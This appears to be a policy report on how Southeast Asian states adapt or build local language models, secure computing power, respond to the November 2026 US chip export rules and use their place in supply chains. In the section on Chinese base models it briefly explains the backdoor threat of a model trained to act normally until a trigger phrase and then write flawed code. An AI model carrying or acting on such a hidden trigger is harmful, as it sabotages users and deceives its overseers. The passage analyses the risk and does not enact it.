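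AI Singapore's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), describes how engineers adapted two Nvidia models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 120 billion, by continuing their training on new text. The smaller model trained on 150 billion more tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion. The main collection of text includes questions and answers in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese, and passages that pair English with a regional language. It also includes code, mathematics and science, because a model can lose its general skills if it trains only on new languages.

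Next the engineers teach the model to follow instructions. They train it on sample requests with good answers in regional languages. They also have it write its own answers, then adjust it towards what a much larger Nvidia model, with 550 billion parameters, would have written at each point. This method is called distillation. Because the smaller model writes the answers, the corrections address mistakes it makes itself. Finally the engineers blend the result with one of Nvidia's own models and test it eight times on questions that native speakers wrote or checked.

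Adapting an existing model is cheap. The final runs for the larger model used about 8,700 hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $26,000 at $3 per chip-hour. That excludes failed runs, data and staff, which surely cost far more, but a small country can still afford to repeat the process whenever a better base model appears.

The larger model's overall score rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Burmese went from 5.0 to 31.4 and Tamil from 21.8 to 56.4, while Indonesian, which was already strong, gained only two points. Nvidia's model was a weak starting point, coming last for translation among the 82 model settings that Burkert and colleagues tested, so the same work on a better base would probably add less. A score of 31.4 in Burmese, on a scale where random guessing scores zero, is too low for a service that tells pensioners what they are owed.

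More training text cannot fully make up for a tokeniser that handles a language poorly. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokeniser because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the trained model. That tokeniser splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's earlier one did. The engineers concluded that a model can train on plenty of text in a language and still improve less in that language than it should.

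Khmer and Lao speakers have the least evidence for choosing a model, because SEA-HELM covers seven languages but neither of theirs. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the Gemma version of v4 was trained on both languages and the Qwen version on neither. A Cambodian ministry should therefore have Khmer speakers mark each model's answers to a few hundred real questions and choose on that basis, whatever the regional ranking.

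### Building from scratch in Malaysia

YTL Corporation, an infrastructure and technology group, developed Malaysia's ILMU language model with Universiti Malaya and launched it in August 2025. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a large national team gathers licensed Malaysian material for it, including educational and government texts, and all the training data stays in the country. ILMU is not built on an existing model, so no foreign developer can change the terms for using it.

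Fulcrum says that ILMU needs considerably more resources than adaptation, but gives neither a cost nor a test score. India's six-month loan of 4,096 chips to Sarvam gives some idea of the scale. That is about 18 million chip-hours, roughly 2,000 times as many as the final runs of the larger SEA-LION model used. Sarvam's allowance also covered experiments and more than one model, so the true gap is smaller, but building from scratch must still cost many times more than adapting.

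A new model also has little room to improve on existing ones in Malay. Nvidia's larger model scored 68.7 in Malay before AI Singapore adapted it and 73.3 afterwards. The case for ILMU therefore depends mostly on control, and on whether people in Malaysia trust it more. Burmese and Khmer speakers would benefit much more from a good model of their own, but there is far less text in those languages to train it on, and their governments have less money to pay for it.

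### Do local models still lead anywhere?

General models have a clear lead in Burmese, one of the few hard cases with a careful public test. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of models on 3,920 items, covering tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. Most of the researchers work at AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, so they had no reason to understate its performance.

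| Model | Burmese score |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, reasoning on | 66.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, reasoning on | 52.4 |
| SEA-LION v4, on Qwen3 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 48.1 |
| SEA-LION v4, on Gemma 3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, reasoning off | 44.6 |
| Sailor 2, 20 billion | 8.6 |

Regional training raised Qwen3's score by five points but lowered Gemma 3's by one, even though the Gemma version was trained on about five times as much extra text. Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, added nearly eight points without regional training. Waiting for a newer model brought a larger gain, as OpenAI's score rose by about 15 points in the nine months between a late-2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

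Regional models also become outdated quickly. Sailor 2, which a Singapore research laboratory built for Southeast Asian languages, scored far below general models of a similar size that came out later. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer general models are probably better still. SEA-LION has also been updated, but its recent scores come from a different set of tests.

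Models built for local languages are more competitive among systems small enough for an office to run itself. Google DeepMind reported that the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 ranked first for Tamil and Filipino and could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Such a model may be more useful to a clinic with a poor internet connection than a stronger one that runs online. AI Singapore has to keep releasing new versions of SEA-LION to stay ahead as better small models come out.

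Smaller regional languages may be another exception. GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, has released a free model that covers Indonesian and four regional languages (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). SEA-HELM covers Indonesian but none of the country's regional languages, so it can't show whether GoTo's model beats general models in those languages.

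### Which public services use them?

Few government services appear to run on Southeast Asian language models. Singapore funded SEA-LION, but built its general assistant, Pair, and its public chatbot with American companies' models. Singapore's government works mainly in English, which helps explain the choice. Its locally adapted tools, such as Transcribe and the LionGuard 2 filter, have narrower uses.

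Singapore's health ministry launched a homegrown medical model called SIMFONI in July 2026, according to Singapore Business Review's *Health ministry unveils homegrown AI model built for patients* (2026). In Indonesia, the team behind Sahabat-AI, a model built on SEA-LION, is working with the government on a platform for citizen services, Fulcrum reports. Neither announcement gives the number of users.

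Companies offer clearer examples. The Singapore bank UOB plans to use MERaLiON to help its relationship managers understand clients in several languages, according to *UOB to deploy A*Star AI model Meralion for customer interactions* (Cher, 2026). If the S$70 million programme was meant to run ministries on local models, it has achieved little so far. But it has also produced more than a trillion tokens of regional text and a set of language tests, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. The text and tests will stay useful even when general models overtake SEA-LION, because a ministry can use the tests to check any model it buys.

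### What adaptation leaves in foreign hands

A country that adapts a model still depends on the base model's developer, including for its licence terms. AI Singapore released its Qwen version of v4.5 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but LLM Reference lists a later model for reading scanned documents under a research-use licence, so a ministry has to check each model separately. A developer cannot easily withdraw the terms of a version people have already downloaded, but it can set stricter ones for the next.

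The base model's biases also mostly survive adaptation. Ye and Daniels, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, note that common commercial models learned mainly from Western material and can repeat stereotypes about Asia. Adaptation adds relatively little text to correct this. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), and the extra Southeast Asian text for SEA-LION v4 was 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of that amount.

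Whoever adapts an open-weight model also takes on the job of making it safe. In early 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, after it let users make sexualised images of women and children. The three countries could not change the model themselves, so they lifted the bans when xAI added restrictions. They could change an open-weight model, but someone would have to do the work. The model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that to its users. A small welfare office that downloads the model because it works well in Tamil could easily miss the warning.

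Countries that adapt foreign models depend on foreign developers continuing to publish better ones. AI Singapore reduces this risk by building SEA-LION on several base models. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, and AI Singapore has since added Nemotron. Indonesia is more exposed because Sahabat-AI depends on both SEA-LION and the foreign model underneath it.

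### The dispute over Chinese base models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that wants to adapt an open-weight model has to decide early on whether it is willing to use a Chinese one. AI Singapore used Alibaba's Qwen for SEA-LION in November 2025, with technical support from the company.

A year later, on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees criticised American companies for also using Chinese open models. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

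The security worry goes beyond data, because a developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a certain phrase, and then, for example, to write software with a hidden flaw. Nobody can find such a trigger by inspecting the model's billions of parameters, and ordinary tests would catch it only by luck. GovInsider reports a similar fear of backdoors for spyware. Chinese developers also have to follow their government's censorship rules, so a model may repeat Beijing's position on the South China Sea, which Vietnam and the Philippines dispute.

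Defenders of Chinese open models reply that nobody can take back downloaded weights. Beijing cannot switch off a copy on a Thai ministry's own machines, and a copy on a machine with no internet connection cannot send data to China. Washington, by contrast, cut off foreign users of two hosted American models in June 2026. That month Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers, who already charged less, could now also present themselves as more reliable.

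The reply is right about access but does not address sabotage or bias. If researchers found a backdoor in a Chinese model, its developer could not recall the copies either, and every office that used one would have to find and replace it. The risk also depends on the job. A model that drafts letters offline for an official to check can do little harm, but one that writes code for a power grid could do a lot.

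The warning that removal would take years seems too strong for a country that plans ahead. AI Singapore's final training runs on the larger Nvidia model took about nine days. Moving every service to the new model would take much longer because each one needs retesting, but a government that already keeps two versions would have done much of that work.

Governments can also choose American open models, including Gemma, Nemotron and Beam, which the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection released in October 2026. Beam reportedly performs about as well on advanced reasoning tests as the main open model from China's Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026).

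For some languages, an American model works better than a Chinese one. Google's Gemma 3 needs fewer than half as many tokens for Khmer as China's Qwen3, and it scored higher in Burmese than a slightly larger Qwen3 model with reasoning turned off. But Nemotron, also American, was very poor at Burmese before it was adapted. A Cambodian or Burmese-speaking buyer would therefore learn more from testing each model than from knowing which country it came from.

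## How do smaller countries get the computing power they need?

Any model a ministry picks has to run on specialised chips. A government needs far fewer of them than the size of the AI industry suggests, and most middle powers could pay for enough to serve their own offices. But importing the chips has become harder. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

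### How much a government needs

A public service the size of Singapore's has 150,000 officers. If each officer sends an AI model 20 requests a day, and each request takes 5,000 tokens for the question, the documents the system adds and the answer, the total is 15 billion tokens a day. To process them all within eight hours, the machines have to handle about 520,000 tokens a second.

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for its own service that help to estimate how many servers this would require. Over one day, an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, together processed 776 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 a second per server. At that speed, 13 servers would be enough for the whole public service.

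A government should not plan on that speed, although chips have improved since. DeepSeek's servers had already processed and stored more than half of the text they read, and reusing stored text takes little computing. A cautious planner might assume 10,000 tokens a second per server, then double the number of servers to cover busy mornings and breakdowns. That comes to 104 servers with 832 chips.

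At $3 per chip-hour, renting those chips around the clock would cost about $22 million a year, or $12 a month for each officer. Singapore spends slightly less per active user on Pair, its general assistant. The estimate is probably high for current use, since Pair's users seem to do only about 13 tasks a month with it, though one task can take several requests.

Agents could increase the computing power a government needs, because an agent may read dozens of files and call the model many times to finish one job. If officers' agents used 20 times as many tokens but spread the work evenly over day and night, the government would need about 350 servers running at the same speed, not counting spares.

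Even that is small compared with a site that trains frontier models. A server with eight of these chips draws around 10 kilowatts, so 104 servers would draw about one megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about a thousand times that capacity. Training also uses thousands of chips on a single job for weeks or months, so they have to be close together and exchange data very quickly. Officers' requests are independent of each other, so a government can spread its servers across several ordinary data centres and use older chips.

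### Renting, owning and bargaining

The easiest way to get compute is to rent it from a foreign cloud company and pay by the token. The public service in the example would use 3.75 trillion tokens over 250 working days. If a cheap open-weight model cost $0.50 per million tokens and a strong hosted one cost $5, the bill would be between $1.9 million and $19 million a year. Either is cheaper than reserving 832 chips, which would sit idle outside the roughly 40 hours a week that officers work. A cloud company can sell those hours to other customers.

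The rented machines can be at home or abroad. Distance hardly affects a chatbot, since writing an answer takes seconds and sending it across an ocean takes a fraction of a second. But a domestic site can keep working if an undersea cable breaks, and it gives local courts and regulators power over the building, although an American operator would still be subject to the CLOUD Act. Small countries such as Laos or Bhutan may not have the choice, because cloud companies build where they expect many customers.

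A state can instead pay for **a national cluster** and share it among ministries, universities and start-ups. India lent Sarvam 4,096 chips, about five times as many as the public service in the example needs. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping a one-megawatt site would cost about $38 million, or 5% of what Singapore committed to its 2023 AI strategy. A site this small would probably cost more per megawatt than a giant one, but most middle powers could still afford it.

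A government that owns its chips can keep a service running if a foreign cloud company withdraws, and local engineers get practice running them. Researchers could use the chips at night. But chips lose value quickly, so the state would have to pay for new ones every few years, and a poorly run cluster may be half unused much of the time. For writing ordinary letters and summaries, renting looks like better value. A small cluster makes more sense as a reserve for services that cannot stop, such as hospital records, and for data that officials will not put in a commercial cloud.

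The third way is to **bargain for access** with companies that want to build data centres, as the UAE has done. These companies need land, electricity, water and permits, which a government controls or can help them get faster.

A country without the UAE's wealth could ask for less computing power. One megawatt could cover all of a government's office work, so a government that approves a 100-megawatt data centre could reserve 1% of the site's capacity. The contract would have to settle which chips the government gets, whether it keeps its share if the site is sold, and who gets priority when chips are scarce. An investor could refuse and build in another country, so a small state has the most leverage when electricity is short elsewhere.

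### What Johor keeps from its data centres

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is Southeast Asia's best-known test of what a place gains by hosting data centres. Singapore held back new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much electricity, and developers turned to Johor for land and power. American and Chinese technology companies have since pledged billions of dollars to Southeast Asia. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which allowed American computing power to serve Chinese demand there.

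A rough calculation for a single 100-megawatt site shows what a host gives and gets.

| Item | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $3.8 billion | Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt |
| Electricity | 876 gigawatt-hours a year | Full power all year |
| Electricity bill | $105 million a year | $0.12 per kilowatt-hour |
| Water | 4.3 million litres a day | 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, with evaporative cooling |
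| Permanent jobs | 200 | A typical staff for a large, highly automated site |

The $3.8 billion investment figure overstates how much Malaysia gains. Most of the money buys chips and servers made by foreign companies, so it is recorded as investment in Malaysia but goes abroad. Construction creates temporary jobs, but the site would provide one permanent job for every $19 million invested. A hospital or factory that cost as much would employ thousands.

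The data centre's largest regular payment to the local economy would be its electricity bill. Part of that pays for fuel, and the grid has to grow to serve the new customer. Demand in Peninsular Malaysia peaks at roughly 20 gigawatts, so each gigawatt of data centres raises the peak that power stations must meet by about 5%. If the utility builds for data centres that never open, other customers may have to pay for the spare capacity.

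The water would supply about 19,000 people using 230 litres a day each. Operators can use treated wastewater or sealed cooling systems instead, though sealed systems usually need more electricity. A state can require either in a permit at little cost to itself, which makes water one of the easier problems to solve.

A country that hosts data centres does not automatically get to use their computing power. The chips belong to the operator or its tenants, who sell the output to whoever pays. Until November 2026, these customers could include the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Without a reserved share of the capacity, the Malaysian state of Johor mostly sells electricity and land to the AI industry. That can be a sound business if the electricity tariff covers the full cost and the tax breaks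 are small, but it does little to help a local clinic use AI.

Hosting data centres also exposes a country to decisions made in Washington. In October 2026, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, was building a large data centre in the Kota Tinggi district of Johor. A month later, a new American export rule centred on Megaspeed's customers and chip purchases.

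### How the American rules reached Southeast Asia

The United States began controlling exports of AI chips in October 2022 to keep the best ones out of China. Chinese companies were buying chips through offices elsewhere, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, soon tightened the rules. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was. The same restriction covers Macau and other places under an American arms embargo.

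In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a far broader measure, the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences worldwide, treated groups of countries differently, and capped the computing power that many countries could import. Companies could win a special status that gave them their own allowance. According to BIS guidance on the rule, chips for those companies would not have counted against the host country's cap. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced closed models.

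Small buyers would have had an easier time because of an exemption for small orders. Each could have received chips totaling up to 26.9 million points of "total processing performance" a year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Each buyer could therefore have received about 1,700 H100s a year, twice what the public service in the earlier example needs.

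Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirements, it was unclear whether a 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned buyers still applied, because the diffusion rule had moved it into the same section. Exporters asked whether they could sell top chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that such sales needed a licence. It told legitimate data centres that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

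The US government had meanwhile relaxed its policy on chip sales to China itself. From 15 January 2026, officials could consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers had to meet strict conditions, including testing by a third party in the United States.

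The May guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a thousand H100s in Johor could therefore rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner there.

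### What the November 2026 rule requires

On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes two main changes for Southeast Asia and formally abolishes the diffusion rule.

One change, which applies worldwide, concerns remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Significant means more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster across buildings, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues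 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social networks, because it sees no comparable security threat in them.

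The other change requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them between owners there, whoever the customer is. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of chips leaking to China unusually high there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipment.

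| Case | Does someone need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Amazon equips its own data centre in Singapore for local customers | No, but the seller must report it |
| Amazon uses new chips there to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | Yes, under the remote-access limit |
| A Malaysian company buys chips to serve Malaysian banks | Yes |
| A Thai ministry buys chips for a national cluster | Yes |
| The Thai ministry rents from an American cloud company in Bangkok | Not for the ministry |

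The seller usually applies for the export licence, but the buyer bears the delay and the risk of refusal. Data centres also have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which can mean tracing shell companies through several countries.

Garekar describes the result as a two-tier environment in which local operators need licences and the big American cloud companies do not. A Thai ministry that wants to own 832 chips, to depend less on American companies, now needs US government approval, but it can rent the same chips from an American company without approval. For these buyers, the diffusion rule might have been the less restrictive of the two because it exempted small orders.

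The limit on remote access is also better at stopping training than everyday use. A Chinese developer needs thousands of connected chips to train a leading model, and no unlicensed data centre could now supply them. But running a finished model does not require one large cluster, so a developer could apparently rent 500 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator exceeding the limit.

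### Washington's case, and Megaspeed

The United States argues that if China cannot buy a chip because of what it could do with it, it should not be allowed to rent the same chip in Malaysia either. The rule's text mentions weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. He added that America's best AI chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy", which is hard to reconcile with the decision ten months earlier to consider H200 sales.

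Megaspeed allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

American investigators began looking into the company in 2024 and joined local police to check its Singapore premises in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to it that month, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. The new rule came out on 16 November 2026.

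The Megaspeed allegations mix two activities. Under the common reading, renting chips to Chinese companies was legal until the new rule, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about some past arrangements. Shipping the chips on to China without a licence was already illegal. Ang reports that Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks without their processors. This suggests smuggling more than remote access, because chips missing from the racks could not be rented out, but it does not show where the chips went.

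The rule's limit on remote access addresses a real gap and burdens only data centres with large Chinese customers. The licence requirement for all five countries is a much less targeted way to stop smuggling, since it treats a Thai hospital like a trader with hidden owners. American ownership does not guarantee that chips won't be smuggled. Super Micro, an American company that supplies servers with Nvidia chips, is under scrutiny in both countries, and Singapore is investigating it over possible false declarations about server purchases.

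Enforcement still needs some check at the border, because once a chip has left for China nobody can get it back. Investigators took more than two years to get this far with one company. A licence at least requires the buyer to identify itself before the chips leave the seller.

### How the region's governments responded

None of the four Southeast Asian governments publicly rejected the US chip export rule. Singapore's ministries for digital development and for trade said they were studying it, talking to affected companies and asking Washington how Singapore firms could secure "trusted access", according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They added that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to break other countries' laws. By 18 November, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to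 CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its own investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, played down the dispute, pointing to cooperation in other areas and to the American AI companies that have opened offices in Singapore.

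Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared and did not want to be a hub for passing American goods to China. Malaysia's trade ministry had already begun checking with customs whether imported chips had been re-exported, and whether legally. Indonesia, which had raided the Megaspeed subsidiary after a request from the FBI, asked its data-centre industry how the rule would affect investment.

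These governments had good reason to be polite. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. They also have few alternatives to American chips. The rule may therefore hurt them more than their quiet response suggests.

The crackdown seems more likely to change who owns the region's data centres than to end the boom, though Garekar writes that it could. American cloud companies can still build in Johor without licences, and they may take over land and power that local operators can no longer use. Operators that relied on Chinese tenants will lose the most. Some investment may also move to the Philippines, which is not one of the five countries, although the limit on Chinese customers applies there too.

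Wen reports that American lawmakers want to add several more controls to the annual defence bill. The rule is still provisional, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The most useful change for a small state would be an exemption for modest orders by ministries, public hospitals and universities. Smugglers could exploit an exemption open to everyone by setting up dozens of small companies, but a public hospital is hard to fake, and an inspector can visit it to count the chips.

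## Can a place in the supply chain give smaller countries bargaining power?

A country can be a major exporter without gaining bargaining power from it. When the United States restricted chip imports by four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026, none of their governments threatened to withhold anything in return. Yet the region's chip export industry is worth roughly $258 billion (Beltran, 2026, *Can Southeast Asia pitch itself as an ‘all-in-one’ chip hub?*), and Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel.

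### What makes a supplier hard to replace

A threat to stop selling works only if it would hurt the buyer more than the seller. That depends on how many rivals the seller has, how long the product would take to replace, how much of the buyer's costs it accounts for, and whether the seller could survive retaliation.

The number of rival suppliers is the easiest factor to check. If five countries make a component, a buyer who loses one can buy from the other four.

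A supplier country's bargaining power also depends on how long its buyers would need to replace it. Suppose a country sells $100 million worth of a component each month to factories that use it to make $2 billion worth of goods. If the factories need two years to find another source, an export ban could cost them $48 billion in output. If they need three months and have two months of stock, they would lose $2 billion, and the supplier would probably lose them as customers for good.

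A supplier also has more bargaining power when its component is a small share of the buyer's costs. In this example the component accounts for 5% of the value of the goods, so if the supplier doubled its price, most factories would pay it while they looked for another supplier. A shipyard would take its order elsewhere if a steel mill did the same.

Small states usually fail when the buyer's government retaliates. It can raise tariffs or withhold technology, and a state that sells a third of its exports to that country will probably back down first, however scarce its component is.

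China met all four conditions in 2025 with rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, new refineries take years to build, and magnets are a tiny part of the price of a car. China could also absorb tariffs for longer than most countries. It announced tighter export controls that October, and within weeks the United States agreed to suspend some of its own restrictions on Chinese companies.

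### The Dutch benchmark

The Netherlands has the best position of any middle power in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML spent about two decades developing its extreme ultraviolet machines, and its rivals Nikon and Canon never brought one to market. A machine costs around €200 million or more, but chipmakers pay because a $20 billion plant can't make the most advanced chips without it.

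The Dutch position is much weaker against the United States. ASML's American subsidiary makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off a part that ASML needs. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept the machines out of China since 2019. The ban has slowed Chinese chipmakers but given China a strong reason to develop its own machine, so a chokepoint can lose its value when a country uses it.

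Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe also weakens its bargaining position by lacking a cohesive semiconductor policy. Chatham House advises countries with a specialised strength to trade it for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute, and to keep the legal power to block foreign takeovers. Such a deal is easier to make before a crisis, while the other side still wants something from the country.

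### How Southeast Asia's positions compare

| Position | Few rivals? | Slow to replace? | Small share of buyer's cost? | Could survive retaliation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Yes, none | Yes, many years | No, but buyers have no choice | Not from the United States | Chokepoint |
| Malaysian assembly and testing | No | Months or longer | Yes | No | Useful |
| Singapore's chip plants | No | Yes, years | Depends on the chip | No | Useful, more so in a shortage |
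| Vietnamese assembly | No | Months or longer | Yes | No | Useful |
| Indonesian nickel | Yes | Partly, as some buyers can use other materials | No | So far | Chokepoint for steel and some batteries, but not for AI |
| Philippine nickel | No | No | No | Doubtful | Useful |

After a factory prints chips on a disc of silicon, other plants cut them apart, seal them in protective packages and test them. By its government's count, Malaysia does about 13% of this work worldwide. In August 2021 Ford stopped building its best-selling pickup at a Kansas City plant because Covid had disrupted the supply of a part from Malaysia. An accidental interruption can therefore hurt a distant buyer within weeks.

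A deliberate shutdown of its chip plants would be much harder for Malaysia to sustain. Foreign companies, including Intel and Infineon, own many of the largest plants, and Taiwan and China both package and test more chips than Malaysia does. Electronics also bring in about 40% of the country's export earnings, so the government would be closing its biggest export industry to disrupt companies that could eventually go elsewhere.

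Singapore's position is somewhat stronger because a new chip plant takes years to build. The country makes about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly memory and the less advanced chips used in cars and appliances. Robert Walker of the Lowy Institute told Beltran that AI supply chains are "hitting their productive limits", which would make any working plant more valuable. But plant owners set the prices in a shortage, and in Singapore they are mostly foreign companies such as America's Micron and Taiwan's UMC. Singapore can bargain with them over land, electricity and tax.

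Vietnam has Intel's largest assembly and testing plant, in Ho Chi Minh City, but only a small share of the world's capacity. It is also vulnerable to retaliation, because it sells nearly a third of its exports to the United States. When President Trump announced a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods in April 2025, Vietnam could not plausibly threaten to close Intel's plant. It offered to remove its own tariffs on American products and settled for a rate of 20% that July.

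Indonesia is the only country in the region that has gained from using its place in a supply chain. It produces around 60% of the world's mined nickel, and in January 2020 it banned exports of raw ore to make companies process it there. Chinese companies built the smelters, and Indonesia's annual exports of nickel products grew from a few billion dollars to more than $30 billion. The European Union won a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia appealed and kept the ban.

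Indonesia's leverage from nickel does not extend to AI, because most nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries. Some carmakers have also switched to batteries without nickel, and Chinese companies control most of Indonesia's refining. Indonesian tin matters more to the chip industry, which uses it to solder chips to circuit boards. Solder is a tiny part of the price of a server, so buyers would tolerate a steep rise in the price of tin. But China, Peru and Malaysia also supply tin, so Indonesia couldn't keep the price high for long.

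The Philippines mines less than a tenth of the world's nickel and ships most of it as raw ore. Its lawmakers considered copying Indonesia's ban on raw ore exports but dropped the idea in 2025, probably wisely. Indonesia could force buyers to build smelters because it had most of the ore, whereas buyers of Philippine ore could buy finished nickel from Indonesia instead.

Southeast Asian governments would also find it expensive to use chips against only one great power. Beltran reports that the region sold $42.2 billion worth of chips and parts to China in 2023 and $15.1 billion to the United States. Helping Washington put pressure on China would put the larger market at risk, while helping Beijing would endanger the supply of American technology that the region's factories need.

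None of these countries holds a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. They can still bargain with companies by offering them reasons to stay, such as faster permits in return for training local engineers or buying from local suppliers. Both great powers also want these countries' cooperation and have made them offers.

### What Washington offers

The main American offer is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and Singapore was the only one from Southeast Asia. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The European Commission signed for the European Union in June. The Netherlands took part in the launch summit, but ITIF does not list it among the seven founding signatories.

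NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the full declaration, which commits members to very little and sets no quantities, deadlines or penalties. Members say they will work together on investment security and coordinate enforcement of rules protecting sensitive technology. They also "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks", including data centres and fibre-optic cables, free from control by "countries or entities of concern". In return, they will "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology.

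The vague wording helps Singapore, because a strict reading of the clause on trusted networks could cause difficulties over Huawei's cloud and AI laboratory there. But a promise to "endeavor" also gives Singapore nothing to enforce, and a company waiting for chips cannot sue the State Department over it.

A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which appears to describe the same text, says the text commits countries to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. That commitment could matter more in practice than the supply chain language, because a government that wants stronger rules for high-risk systems, as Vietnam does, would find it harder to sign.

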